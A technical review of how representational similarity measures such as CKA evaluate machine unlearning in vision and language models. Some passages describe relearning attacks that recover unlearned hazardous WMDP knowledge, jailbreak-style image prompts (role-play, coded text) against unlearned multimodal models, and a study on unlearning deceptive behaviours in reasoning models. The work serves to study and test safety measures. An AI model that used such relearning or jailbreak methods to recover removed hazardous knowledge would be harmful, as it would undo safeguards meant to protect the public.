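A classifier can detect unlearning in a language model's activations almost perfectly, even when the model is answering questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied RMU and NPO to four chat models with 7 to 34 billion weights. The forget set was WMDP, including its biology and cybersecurity questions. They recorded the activations just before the output while each model wrote its answers, and trained a small neural network on them to tell unlearned models from the originals. Half of the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

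On new questions, the classifier was right 98.3% to 100% of the time for RMU and 99.4% to 100% for NPO. The new questions included general ones from MMLU and from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat prompts.

A second classifier that used only the written answers did nearly as well for NPO, which had visibly damaged the models. Yi-34B's MMLU score, for example, fell from 72.4% to 41.5%. RMU did less damage. For Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, the text classifier was right only 53.7% of the time on MMLU questions, barely better than guessing, while the activation classifier was right 98.6% of the time. A model can therefore write much like its original and still have clearly different activations.

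RMU changes only a few layers, and its effect was easiest to find there. The activations in those layers had shifted along their main direction of variation. No such shift was visible at the final layer, so Chen and colleagues used a supervised form of UMAP, a technique that projects long vectors onto a plane. This separated the two models cleanly, but partly because the method uses the labels to arrange the points. The classifier's accuracy on new questions is better evidence that their activations differ.

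A classifier could almost certainly also tell the original model from one that had never seen the forget set. Units don't correspond between models trained from different seeds, so a classifier that takes raw activations as input could easily distinguish a retrained model from the original. A model fine-tuned only on the retain set would be closer to the original, but its weights would still differ. The classifier receives 409,600 numbers for each answer from Zephyr-7B, so it could pick up small differences.

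Being able to detect unlearning therefore doesn't show that it has failed, since even exact unlearning would produce a model that differs from the original. To test the formal goal, a study would train the classifier on several unlearned and several retrained models, then test it on held-out models.

Chen and colleagues also have no control for ordinary fine-tuning, so their classifier might detect only that the weights have changed. Their tests across models are some evidence that unlearning leaves a more specific mark. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B recognised RMU 99.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-14B and 98.9% in Yi-34B, but only 75.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance on all the others. They had to pad or compress the activations to make them the same length, so whatever transferred was probably coarse, such as the overall size of the activations.

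The models' behaviour on the forgotten subject is a better reason to think that these marks differ from those of a never-exposed model. After RMU, the models produced strings of broken words, whereas someone who had never studied the subject would guess or give fluent wrong answers. On WMDP questions, the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token predictions, which measures its uncertainty, rose from 4.4 to 7.3 after RMU and fell to 0.0 after NPO, meaning the model gave a single token a probability of practically 1. It is hard to see why leaving out some training text would cause either result. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text would make a good control.

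### Which directions unlearning changes

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component and how much of that movement relearning reversed.

Gradient ascent changed the activations mostly along the few components with the highest variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes along low-variance components. Other unlearning methods produced the same pattern.

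The paper derives both findings from a simplified, linear model of training. If σₖ² is the variance of the activations along component *k*, the expected squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to σₖ². After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been undone is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where *c* is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has undone 99% of the change along the larger one, it has undone only about 4.5% of the change along the smaller one.

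Xiao and colleagues describe the low-variance components as largely unchanged, which is true only in absolute terms. If the squared change is proportional to the variance, every component moves by about the same fraction of its normal spread. Unlearning could then disturb a fact stored along a low-variance direction as much, relative to that spread, as one stored along a high-variance direction.

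Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) is meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. It removes the average activation and the highest-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts mainly on the low-variance directions. Its developers combine it with two existing techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks toward a right angle with the original outputs, and CIR filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

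Their relearning test is stricter than fine-tuning on the whole forget set. After the model unlearns all the facts, the attacker retrains it on 80% of them, and the researchers test it on the other 20%. The two groups overlap as little as possible, so the retraining shouldn't teach the model the tested facts. If the model can recall them afterward, they were probably still in its weights. The table shows the results for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where guessing would score 25%.

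| Model | Accuracy on forgotten facts (%) | After relearning (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU and MLP Breaking hid the facts without removing them, since almost all of the lost accuracy came back. MCU alone helped only slightly. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and adding MCU reduced the recovered accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%. That reduction seems to depend on which directions MCU removes, because removing 32 random directions instead of the largest ones gave a recovered accuracy of 37.6%, about the same as removing none.

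These results matter for CKA because it gives most of its weight to high-variance directions, which relearning restores most easily. CKA may therefore return to 1 after relearning even if lasting changes remain in other directions. An unlearning method that works mainly on low-variance directions could also leave CKA with the original model near 1 and look superficial, even though it is unusually hard to reverse. Xiao and colleagues don't report CKA, so this is a prediction.

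The mean PCA distance that Xu and colleagues propose uses only the first two components. They argue that a large distance after unlearning predicts poor recovery. This holds for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, where the average distance was 133 in the irreversible case and about 12 in the reversible one at the lower learning rate. But in one comparison from their Llama-3-8B-Instruct results, the larger distance came with better recovery. After gradient ascent, the distance was 2.56, and relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 0% to 77.2%. After NPO at a higher learning rate, the distance was 1.26, but accuracy rose only from 20.6% to 43.6%. Lasting changes along smaller components would explain this, though the paper doesn't test for them.

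Xiao and colleagues also measure all changes relative to the original model. Their method could be applied to TOFU by measuring how activations differ along each component between the original model and one fine-tuned only on the retain data. If leaving out the forget data mainly changes activations along the small components, methods that act on the large ones are changing the wrong part of the activations.

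## How do the choice of layer and of test inputs change the answer?

The measured similarity between an original model and a retrained one can depend on both the layer and the test images. Yong and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the 5,000 airplane images as the forget set. The original model, which had gone through no unlearning, had a CKA of around 0.9 with a retrained model at the first three of the four layers they examined. At the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the layer that computes the class scores, the CKA was 0.58 on airplane images and 0.92 on images of the other nine classes.

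### Early layers hardly differ

Yong and colleagues compared six unlearning methods at all four layers. In the first three layers, every method scored close to the original model except Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, both of which had lowered accuracy on the retained classes. Early-layer scores can therefore help detect a damaged network, but they can't distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

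One likely reason is that early layers mostly compute edges, colours and textures, which a classifier needs for every class. Another is that the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. If the original and retrained models shared those weights, that would partly explain why their early layers agree.

Vision transformers show the same pattern. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, removed 3,000 training images from CIFAR-100, including a third that the model had probably memorized and a third that it probably hadn't. They tested ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that merges neighbouring image patches in stages, and measured CKA layer by layer for all three pairs of models under two unlearning methods, fine-tuning and NegGrad+. Early layers were highly similar in every pair. Most of the change was in the later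 blocks and the final normalization layer, and it came abruptly near the end of ViT-Small and in steps in Swin-Tiny.

Zhao and colleagues found that their unlearned models did well on output tests but were not necessarily closer internally to the retrained model than the original was. NegGrad+ raised the tug-of-war score, which compares a model's accuracies with the retrained model's, from 0.619 to 0.931 on ViT-Small and from 0.670 to 0.975 on Swin-Tiny. They conclude that successful unlearning doesn't require reproducing the internal path of retraining.

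That conclusion depends on defining success by outputs. The formal goal also constrains activations, and by that standard the maps could equally be a sign of failure. They could also indicate neither success nor failure. The forget set was only 6% of the training images, and the retrained models still classified about 69% of it correctly, so removing those images may have changed the activations less than changing the random seed would. Checking this would require a second retrained model, which the maps don't include.

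In language models, the contrast between depths can be sharper. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compared two models, QwQ and R1, with their unlearned versions at every eighth layer up to layer 64. It used test prompts under two contrasting conditions and found the direction that separates the conditions in the original model's activations. At layer 8, unlearning hardly changed this direction, with a cosine of 0.88 for QwQ and 0.95 for R1. At layer 56, the activations for one condition moved along it from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. Examining only layer 8 would therefore suggest that unlearning had done very little.

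CKA might miss even the change at layer 56. Mirroring every activation along one direction preserves all dot products between inputs, so if the prompts under the other condition had also switched sides, the CKA score could stay close to 1.

Averaging over layers also hides local changes. If ten of a model's twelve layers have a similarity score of 0.99 and two have a score of 0.60, the average is 0.925. Averaging therefore makes a method that edits only a few layers appear to change the model little, even if activation patching identifies those layers as encoding the knowledge.

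Yong and colleagues also repeated their comparison with SVCCA and found a similar pattern, with scores close together in the early layers and further apart at the penultimate one. But the control, another retrained model, scored lower under SVCCA than under CKA at the last two layers, so the unlearned models looked closer to retraining. Yong and colleagues attribute the control's lower score to SVCCA's weakness at matching networks from different random starts, which Kornblith and colleagues' matching test supports. Even so, how far an unlearned model falls short of the control depends on the measure. Yong and colleagues call the SVCCA check qualitative because it used a single retrained reference.

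### The same models on forgotten and retained images

For the penultimate layer, Yong and colleagues retrained ten models with different seeds, which took about one GPU-hour, and kept an eleventh as a control. They tested the two versions of POUR and five methods that they class as output-oriented. The five were SCRUB; Boundary Shrink, which shifts the decision boundary; UNSIR, which impairs the model with noise and then repairs it; SSD, which dampens selected weights; and Amnesiac, a method from 2021. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the forgotten class.

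| Model | Accuracy on airplanes (%) | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | CKA with retrained models, other classes | Probe accuracy on airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2 |
| Held-out retrained | 0.0 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7 |
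| SSD | 0.0 | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2 |

On retained images, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.914 and 0.936, so the original model, at 0.916, was as close to the retrained models as they were to each other. On airplanes, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836, and the original model scored far lower. If the test used only retained images, unlearning would have nothing to fix, and the best strategy would be to leave the original model unchanged.

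No method came near the range on airplanes. POUR-D came closest, but closed only 23% of the gap between the original model and the control. SCRUB and Amnesiac were further from the retrained models than the original was, despite having zero accuracy on airplanes and about 98% or more on the other classes.

A resampling test checked whether chance could explain these shortfalls. It resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times and counted how often each method fell outside the resulting range on six measures, including the two CKA scores. Every method fell outside more than 99% of the time on all six, except POUR-P on the two measures that used retained images, where the result was inconclusive. The control fell outside at most 2% of the time on five measures. On the sixth, the direction of the average shift on airplanes, it fell outside 18% of the time, so that measure gives some false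 alarms.

The direction test also depends on the inputs. On airplane images, every method moved the average activation in roughly the same direction as retraining did, with cosines from 0.70 to 0.93, against 0.96 for the control. This is weak evidence of resemblance, since even UNSIR, which wrecked the network, scored 0.70. On retained images, the cosines ranged from −0.34 to 0.40, against 0.54 for the control, and SCRUB and Boundary Shrink moved the average activation more than 4.5 times as far as retraining did.

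Yong and colleagues argue that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the airplanes. The evidence is clearest for the models that changed least, which are the original model and the two versions of POUR. Their CKA with the retrained models was lower along that direction than along 100 random directions or the 45 directions that connect pairs of retrained models, while the rest of the space matched unusually well. For SCRUB and SSD, the effect was weak or absent compared with random directions.

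CKA and the linear probe also give different answers about which methods worked. The probe was almost exactly as accurate on SCRUB's encoder as on the retrained model's, yet SCRUB's CKA on airplanes was below the original model's. POUR-P had nearly the best CKA, but the class was most recoverable from its encoder. The probe measures whether airplanes can be told apart from the other classes, while CKA on airplanes alone measures how airplane images are arranged relative to each other.

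Relearning speed gives a third ranking. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five airplane images and counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of new airplane images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD needed 25 to 35 epochs and POUR-D 15 or 16, and both kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes than the retrained models did. Amnesiac, whose CKA with retraining was 0.087, did not reach 90% within the time allowed. A low CKA on the forgotten class therefore doesn't reliably predict that a model will relearn the class quickly.

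### Changes shared by all the test inputs

CKA centers the activations, so it is unaffected by any change that is the same for every test input, such as a fixed vector added to the activations of every airplane when all the inputs are airplanes.

Yong and colleagues use such a case to prove that matching outputs don't guarantee matching activations. They take a retrained model and add a fixed vector to its activations for every forgotten image. The last layer ignores this vector, so the activations change but the outputs don't. CKA computed separately on the forgotten and retained images would be exactly 1 for each, so neither score in the table would reveal the difference.

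The added vector lowers CKA when the test set mixes forgotten images with others. Suppose one unit has values of +1 and −1 that are unrelated to the class, and the added vector puts a 2 in a second unit for forgotten images only. If half of the test images are forgotten, the second unit is +1 or −1 after centering, and CKA falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) worked with three models that take both text and images. They trained the models to stop answering harmful text requests, using gradient ascent on the harmful answers and ordinary training on a fixed refusal. They then compared each unlearned model with its original on 100 examples each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the last ones, most of all for harmful inputs of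 the kind used in training.

LLaVA, one of the three models, was an exception. After training on text alone, it also stopped complying with harmful requests presented as images of text, as the share of its replies without a refusal phrase fell from 86% to 1%. Yet its CKA on harmful images was 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed a decision boundary near the output and barely changed the internal representations.

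A CKA of 0.95 doesn't establish that the representations barely changed, since it means that the Gram matrix changed by at least 31%. More importantly, CKA was computed separately for each kind of input, so a shift common to all harmful images would not affect the score. Training on one fixed refusal could easily produce such a shift, and computing CKA over harmful and safe images together would test for it. The comparison also lacked a model that had never trained on the harmful text, so we don't know what CKA such a model would have had.

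The drop in harmful answers is smaller by another measure. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 34% of LLaVA's replies as unsafe before unlearning and 0.4% afterwards. The drop is also specific to those images. On 90 other images of harmful requests, in eleven styles including role-play and coded text, the classifier rated 16% of the same unlearned model's replies as unsafe. The 100 harmful images in a CKA comparison may be just as unrepresentative.

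### What each set of inputs favours

The forget set is the most sensitive choice, because the original model trained on those examples and the retrained one didn't. If the forget set consists of airplane photographs, a difference between the models on them could arise because the original model memorized those particular files or because it learned what airplanes look like. New airplane photographs help separate the two effects, since neither model has seen them. The training examples are the better test if a deletion request concerns the files, and new photographs are better if the aim is to remove the concept.

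Retained examples are good for detecting damage. As the CIFAR-10 results show, they favour methods that change very little.

Tests on data from another task also tend to favour the original model over unlearned ones, unless that task draws on the forgotten classes, as in Kim and colleagues' tests with birds. Dolgova and colleagues studied the unlearning of 20% of CIFAR-100 in ViT-Tiny models, using flower photographs to measure how many of the retrained models' features each model lacked, where 0 is a perfect match. The original model scored 0.049, the best unlearning method 0.050, and the other seven between 0.079 and 0.160. This is a reasonable test of whether a model will still be useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has forgotten anything.

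The choice of test inputs doesn't always make much difference. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the CKA between every pair of layers within one language model, and the maps look much the same on different datasets but differ between models. However, these maps describe a network's broad organisation, and losing one class or one fact is a much finer change.

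Choosing test inputs carefully can also make CKA more sensitive to a single fact. In the earlier worked example, deleting the fact unit barely lowered the score because the topic varied ten times as widely as the fact. If the questions covered closely related topics, so that the topic varied only as much as the fact, the same deletion would lower the score to 0.71. A test for a forgotten birthplace should therefore use many identically worded questions about similar people with different birthplaces, and leave out the footballers.

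### Which token to compare

Because CKA needs one row per input, researchers have to decide which of a language model's token vectors supply it.

Researchers usually measure activations at the last token of the prompt when they want to know what the model is about to do. This works well for "The novelist was born in", where the next word is the answer, but less well for a question in a chat, where the prompt often ends in a formatting marker and the reply may begin with "She" rather than the answer. Activations at the end of a chat prompt probably reflect the style of the coming reply, such as a refusal, more than the facts in it.

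*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* notes that comparing activations at the last prompt token can't show whether the internal precursor of the behaviour survived unlearning. A probe at that position could tell the two prompt conditions apart with 93% to 99% accuracy after unlearning, but a second probe could barely predict which items the original model would give way on. The second probe scored at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

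Averaging over all tokens includes every position but dilutes local changes. If a fact affects the activations at two of a text's 40 tokens, the average moves only a twentieth as far as each of those two vectors. The maximum drop in CKA grows with the square of the relative change, so if everything else varies as much as before, the largest possible drop is 400 times smaller. Averages are useful for finding general damage, but they make the removal of a fact look like no change.

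The tokens that carry the fact give the most sensitive comparison. Lee and colleagues' patching study uses the positions just before each token of the answer. This requires knowing how the answer is worded and using text that has not already stated the fact. In "She was born in Spain, and her home country is", the answer has already appeared, so even a model never trained on text about the novelist could encode "Spain" at the last token.

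Balaji and colleagues don't say which tokens their scores come from. If they averaged over the whole prompt, LLaVA could score 0.95 even with a large change at a few positions.

### What a comparison has to report

Raw similarity scores can mislead when compared across studies. Le and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both used POUR-D to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then computed linear CKA with retrained models on the forgotten images. The first study reports 0.31 and the second 0.63. But the original models scored 0.26 and 0.58, so POUR-D raised the score by 0.05 in each study. The training recipes differed, and the choice of forgotten class may have too.

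For a reader to interpret a CKA score between an unlearned and a retrained model, the study needs to give:

- The scores for all three pairs of models, and the range between several retrained models, at the same layer and on the same inputs. The unlearned model's score can only be informative where the original falls outside that range.
- Every layer, or a reason for choosing one that doesn't depend on the results.
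- How each model was trained, including any pretrained weights that they share.
- Which inputs it used, how many, and whether either model trained on them. Forgotten and retained examples need separate scores, plus a joint score to catch shifts that affect a whole group.
- The kernel and the estimator, because the ordinary formula inflates scores on small forget sets.
- For language models, the exact prompts, the token positions, and whether the text states the fact before the position compared.

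## If the outputs match, do hidden differences matter?

Networks can compute the same answers in different ways, so an unlearned model might differ internally from a retrained one and still have lost everything it should. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou took roughly this view of their vision transformers, which did well on output tests but did not necessarily become more similar to retrained models internally. If they are right, a low CKA score with a retrained model is not evidence that unlearning failed.

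Two networks can produce the same outputs from very different activations. Suppose a network has two linear layers, so that it multiplies an input first by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. Inserting any invertible matrix after the first layer and its inverse before the second can greatly change the activations between them, but the output stays the same because the two insertions cancel. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyse two-layer linear networks and run simulations with nonlinear ones. They find that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and can compute similar functions without having similar representations. They also find that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have to use representations specific to the task. Ordinary training is noisy too, so the representations of trained networks may vary less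 than the algebra allows.

How much hidden differences matter depends on what people do with the models next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as similarity on the task of reconstructing the input. Models that match on this task match on every other task whose answer depends only on the input. Models that match on an easier task may have discarded different details that the task didn't need. For example, a retrained and an unlearned classifier could give the same output for every picture while only one of them still has the details that distinguish airplanes from birds. That difference would matter if someone later trained both models to recognise airplanes.

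Dolgova and colleagues reply to the objection mainly by arguing that two models whose outputs match right after unlearning can diverge with further training. Companies keep training models after unlearning, to adapt them to new tasks or to handle the next deletion request, and attackers may fine-tune them to recover what unlearning removed.

### What one update reveals

Take a retrained and an unlearned model that give identical scores for each of N inputs. Each model computes its scores by multiplying an input's activations φ(x) by the weights of its last layer, the prediction head. Now update only the two heads, by one step of gradient descent on a single example xᵢ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, gᵢ, is the same in both models because their scores are the same. With step size η, the scores for any other input xⱼ change by

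$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)\big)\,g_i.$$

The effect of one example on another therefore depends on the dot product of their activations, which is an entry of the Gram matrix. Wherever the two models have different entries, their scores now differ. Dolgova and colleagues repeat the update separately for every example and add up the disagreements:

$$\|K-L\|_F^2=\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\|P_i-Q_i\|_F}{\eta\,\|g_i\|}\right)^2.$$

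Here Pᵢ holds the retrained model's scores for all N inputs after the update on example *i*, and Qᵢ holds the unlearned model's. K and L are the uncentered Gram matrices of the retrained and unlearned models. The total disagreement, adjusted for the size of the step and the gradient, equals the squared difference between K and L. It is at least as large as the squared difference between the centered matrices, which CKA compares.

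In the earlier example with novelists and footballers, one model has a topic unit with values of ±10 and a fact unit with values of ±1. The other has the sizes swapped, and its head compensates, so the two give the same answers. An engineer then updates both heads on the novelist born in Spain. In both models, that input's dot product is 101 with itself and −101 with the other footballer. Its dot product with the other novelist is 99 in the first model and −99 in the second, and its dot product with the footballer born in Spain is −99 in the first and 99 in the second. The update therefore carries over to the other novelist in the first model and to the footballer born in Spain in the second.

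The result covers only changes to the head. It is least useful for examples that both models get right, because gᵢ is then close to zero and the real disagreement is tiny. It applies best to relearning, because a retrained model usually gets the forgotten classes wrong and the gradients on them are large.

It also counts some differences that few people would call a failure to unlearn. If one model's activations are twice as large and its head weights half as large, the outputs match and the CKA is 1, but the same update moves its scores four times as far, which is equivalent to a higher learning rate. The proof also applies to two retrained models, which would drift apart in the same way if they had identical outputs but different Gram matrices. An unlearned model's disagreement with a retrained model therefore matters only if it exceeds the disagreement between two retrained models.

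Dolgova and colleagues also consider differences that are harmless in a stricter sense, where the unlearned model's head would give the same scores if it received the retrained model's activations. The difference then lies entirely in directions that don't affect the head's scores. They prove that the difference stays harmless after an update on a training example only if, at every input, it is at a right angle to that example's activations.

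Yong and colleagues' example shows how easily this fails. They add a fixed vector to every airplane's activations, in a direction where the last layer has no weight. An update on one airplane gives the last layer some weight in that direction, because that airplane's activations contain the vector. The scores of all the airplanes then shift together.

If the training examples are varied enough for their activations to span the whole layer, no difference in activations stays harmless through all the updates. Such examples always exist for simple feed-forward networks with full-rank weight matrices, no layer wider than the one before it, and an activation function that is either leaky ReLU or smooth, such as tanh. ResNets and transformers don't meet these conditions, and the examples the proof needs might not be ones anyone would train on.

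### When deletion calls for a new feature

Unlearning methods mostly try to weaken what the original model learned from the forget set. That isn't enough to match the retrained model in the small problem mentioned earlier, where Dolgova and colleagues prove that retraining adds a feature the original never had.

Each example has a label *y* of 1 or −1, a number *s* that reveals the label (the shortcut), and two bits, z₁ and z₂, each 1 or −1. The product z₁z₂ is 1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. This is the XOR pattern, in which neither bit is useful without the other. The forget set makes up a fraction ε of the data.

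| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut | Size of the bits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − ε | c·y | √ε | z₁z₂ |
| Forget set | ε | c·y | √(1 − ε) | −z₁z₂ |

The shortcut works in both groups, but the XOR pattern reverses in the forget set. The forget set is small and its bits are large, and the two groups' evidence about the pattern cancels exactly. The network has one weight for the shortcut and two squared terms that can express the XOR pattern:

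$$f(x)=as+\tfrac12(u^\top\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v^\top\tilde z)^2,$$

where z̃ stands for the scaled bits. During training on all the data, only the shortcut weight *a* changes. The XOR feature has a strength of exactly zero throughout, where strength means the variance of the activations along that feature. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the evidence for XOR. The shortcut weight still grows during retraining, but the XOR terms grow exponentially by comparison, and the shortcut's share of the variance shrinks towards zero.

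Unlearning with random labels ends somewhere else. Labels drawn by coin flip push the scores of forgotten examples towards zero. In this network, the score of a forgotten example is the XOR part minus the shortcut part, up to a sign, so training settles where the two parts are equal. At that point, the strength of the shortcut relative to the XOR feature is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{shortcut}}}{\lambda_{\text{XOR}}}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

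The ratio is 9.5 for a forget set of 5% and 49.5 for one of 1%, while under retraining it tends to zero. The unlearned model relies more on the shortcut when the deletion is smaller. Adding ordinary training on the retain set, a common way to protect a model's accuracy, leads to the same ratio.

Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance, but the time it takes can come arbitrarily close to the time for retraining if the initial weights are small or the shortcut is strong. The delay comes from the original model's confidence. The longer that model has trained, the smaller its gradients are on examples it already gets right, and ascent starts from those gradients.

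This proof shows only that the effect can happen, and its assumptions are delicate. The cancellation has to be exact, and with a 5% forget set the forgotten bits are about 4.4 times as large as the retained ones. Dolgova and colleagues acknowledge that some real deletions may leave a model's features essentially unchanged. Their experiments on ViT-Tiny are better evidence that deletion both removes and adds features in practice. When they retrained without 20% of CIFAR-100, the features found only in the original models were comparable in magnitude to those found only in the retrained ones.

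### Measuring missing and leftover features separately

Those comparisons use the measure, mentioned earlier, that scores missing and extraneous features separately and compares groups of models instead of single ones.

Dolgova and colleagues find the principal components of each model's centered activations on a shared set of inputs. Each component has a response pattern (one number per input) and a strength (the variance along it). They keep the strongest components (75 per model for ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100) and cluster components from different models whose response patterns correlate. Each cluster is a feature *t*, with an average pattern and an average strength wₜ.

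To check whether a second group of models has the feature, they find the highest correlation, ρₜ, between its average pattern and any of the strongest components in that group. The penalty for a poor match is

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\{1,\rho_t/\gamma\}^2},$$

which is 0 if the correlation reaches a threshold γ and 1 if there is no correlation at all. The directional feature discrepancy from a reference group R to another group M is the size of the penalties, weighted by strength:

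$$D(R,M)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t (w_t d_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

With retrained models as R and unlearned models as M, this measures the retrained features that the unlearned models lack. Swapping the two measures the features that the unlearned models should not have. The two-sided version combines them:

$$D_{\leftrightarrow}=\sqrt{D(R,M)^2+\frac{\|w_M\|^2}{\|w_R\|^2}\,D(M,R)^2}.$$

Earlier, a retrained model with features A and B had a CKA of 0.71 both with an unlearned model that had only A and with one that had A, B, C and D. Treating each model as a group of one, the new measure distinguishes them:

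| Unlearned model has | CKA | Missing features | Extraneous features | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Like CKA, the measure gives little weight to a fact that accounts for little variance, and it misses any fact outside the strongest 75 components. It also ignores differences in strength between matched features. Dolgova and colleagues checked these differences separately and found that several methods had recovered the right features but at quite different strengths, especially on the forgotten images.

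### Eight methods under further training

The main experiment removed 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from pretrained ViT-Tiny models and used 20 seeds for every group. The test set covers all 100 classes, so a model that has forgotten 20 of them can score at most 80%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a new head trained on each frozen encoder to classify Flowers-102 images.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Missing features, flowers | Accuracy, flowers (%) |
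|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 70.8 | 0 | 90.29 |
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 86.7 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8 | 70.6 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 66.3 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 65.0 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 65.4 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
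| Random labels | 0.4 | 65.1 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Unlearned models that lack more of the retrained model's features are less accurate on flowers, with NegGrad+ the only exception. Unlearning with random labels left accuracy on flowers nearly 15 points below retraining, although accuracy on the forgotten classes almost exactly matched the retrained model's. A company that deleted images this way and later adapted the model to a new task would get lower accuracy than if it had retrained, and the usual tests would not detect this.

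However, the flower test doesn't measure forgetting. Influence unlearning, which uses gradients to estimate how the weights would differ without the images to be forgotten, came closest to the retrained model on flowers because it had hardly changed the original model. The resulting model still classified every image it was meant to forget correctly.

Replacing the head can hide this failure. When the researchers gave the influence-unlearned encoder a new head, trained only on the retain set, the model's accuracy on the forgotten classes dropped to zero. Its accuracy was then within half a point of the retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets, even though its encoder was almost identical to the original's. All eight methods scored practically zero on the forgotten classes after the same treatment, since a head trained without any labels for a class does not learn to predict it.

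Hidden differences can show up in accuracy when a model relearns some of the forgotten data. Dolgova and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a new head on the retain set plus half of the forgotten images, and tested it on all the forgotten images. They did the same with retrained encoders and measured the gap in accuracy, which grew with the two-sided discrepancy on the forgotten images. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster, and the researchers think these encoders still have the features that make the forgotten classes easy to recover.

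Representation Unlearning, which deliberately changes the encoder, is the best example of why matching outputs is not enough. Its three standard accuracies were on average one point from the retrained model's, the closest of the eight methods. But it also had the largest feature discrepancy on the forgotten images and one of the largest gaps after partial relearning.

Some unlearned encoders relearned the forgotten classes better than retrained encoders did, and others relearned them worse, so the discrepancy predicts the size of the gap but not its direction. Encoders that relearn worse have probably suffered general damage, which is a different problem from leftover knowledge.

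### Repairing the mismatch

A correlation across eight methods doesn't show that the mismatched features cause the gaps. To test whether they do, Dolgova and colleagues paired each unlearned model with a retrained model from the same seed and edited the unlearned model's activations. They removed components with no counterpart in the retrained models and added the retrained model's responses for the missing features. They did this in four steps, each correcting at least another quarter of the measured mismatch, and trained a new head after each step.

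For SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. Removing the unmatched features too reduced the gap after partial relearning. LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ also moved closer to retrained models. The relearning result held for forgotten images not used to choose the edits.

The controls added random responses instead of the retrained model's. On the flower and pet tasks, the random responses did not produce the same improvement. Under partial relearning, removing SalUn's unmatched features and adding random responses also helped, but less than adding the retrained model's responses. With AMUN, adding random responses made the gap larger.

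These experiments show that the measured differences are enough to change a model's later behaviour, but they give weaker evidence about which differences matter. Adding the retrained model's responses gives the new head direct access to part of the retrained encoder, so some movement towards retraining is almost guaranteed. The random responses were projections of the unlearned model's own activations onto random directions, which a linear head can already compute. A stricter control would add retrained features that the unlearned model already matched, to test whether the missing ones have a special role.

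The repairs also need a retrained model, so they are a way to diagnose unlearning and can't replace retraining.

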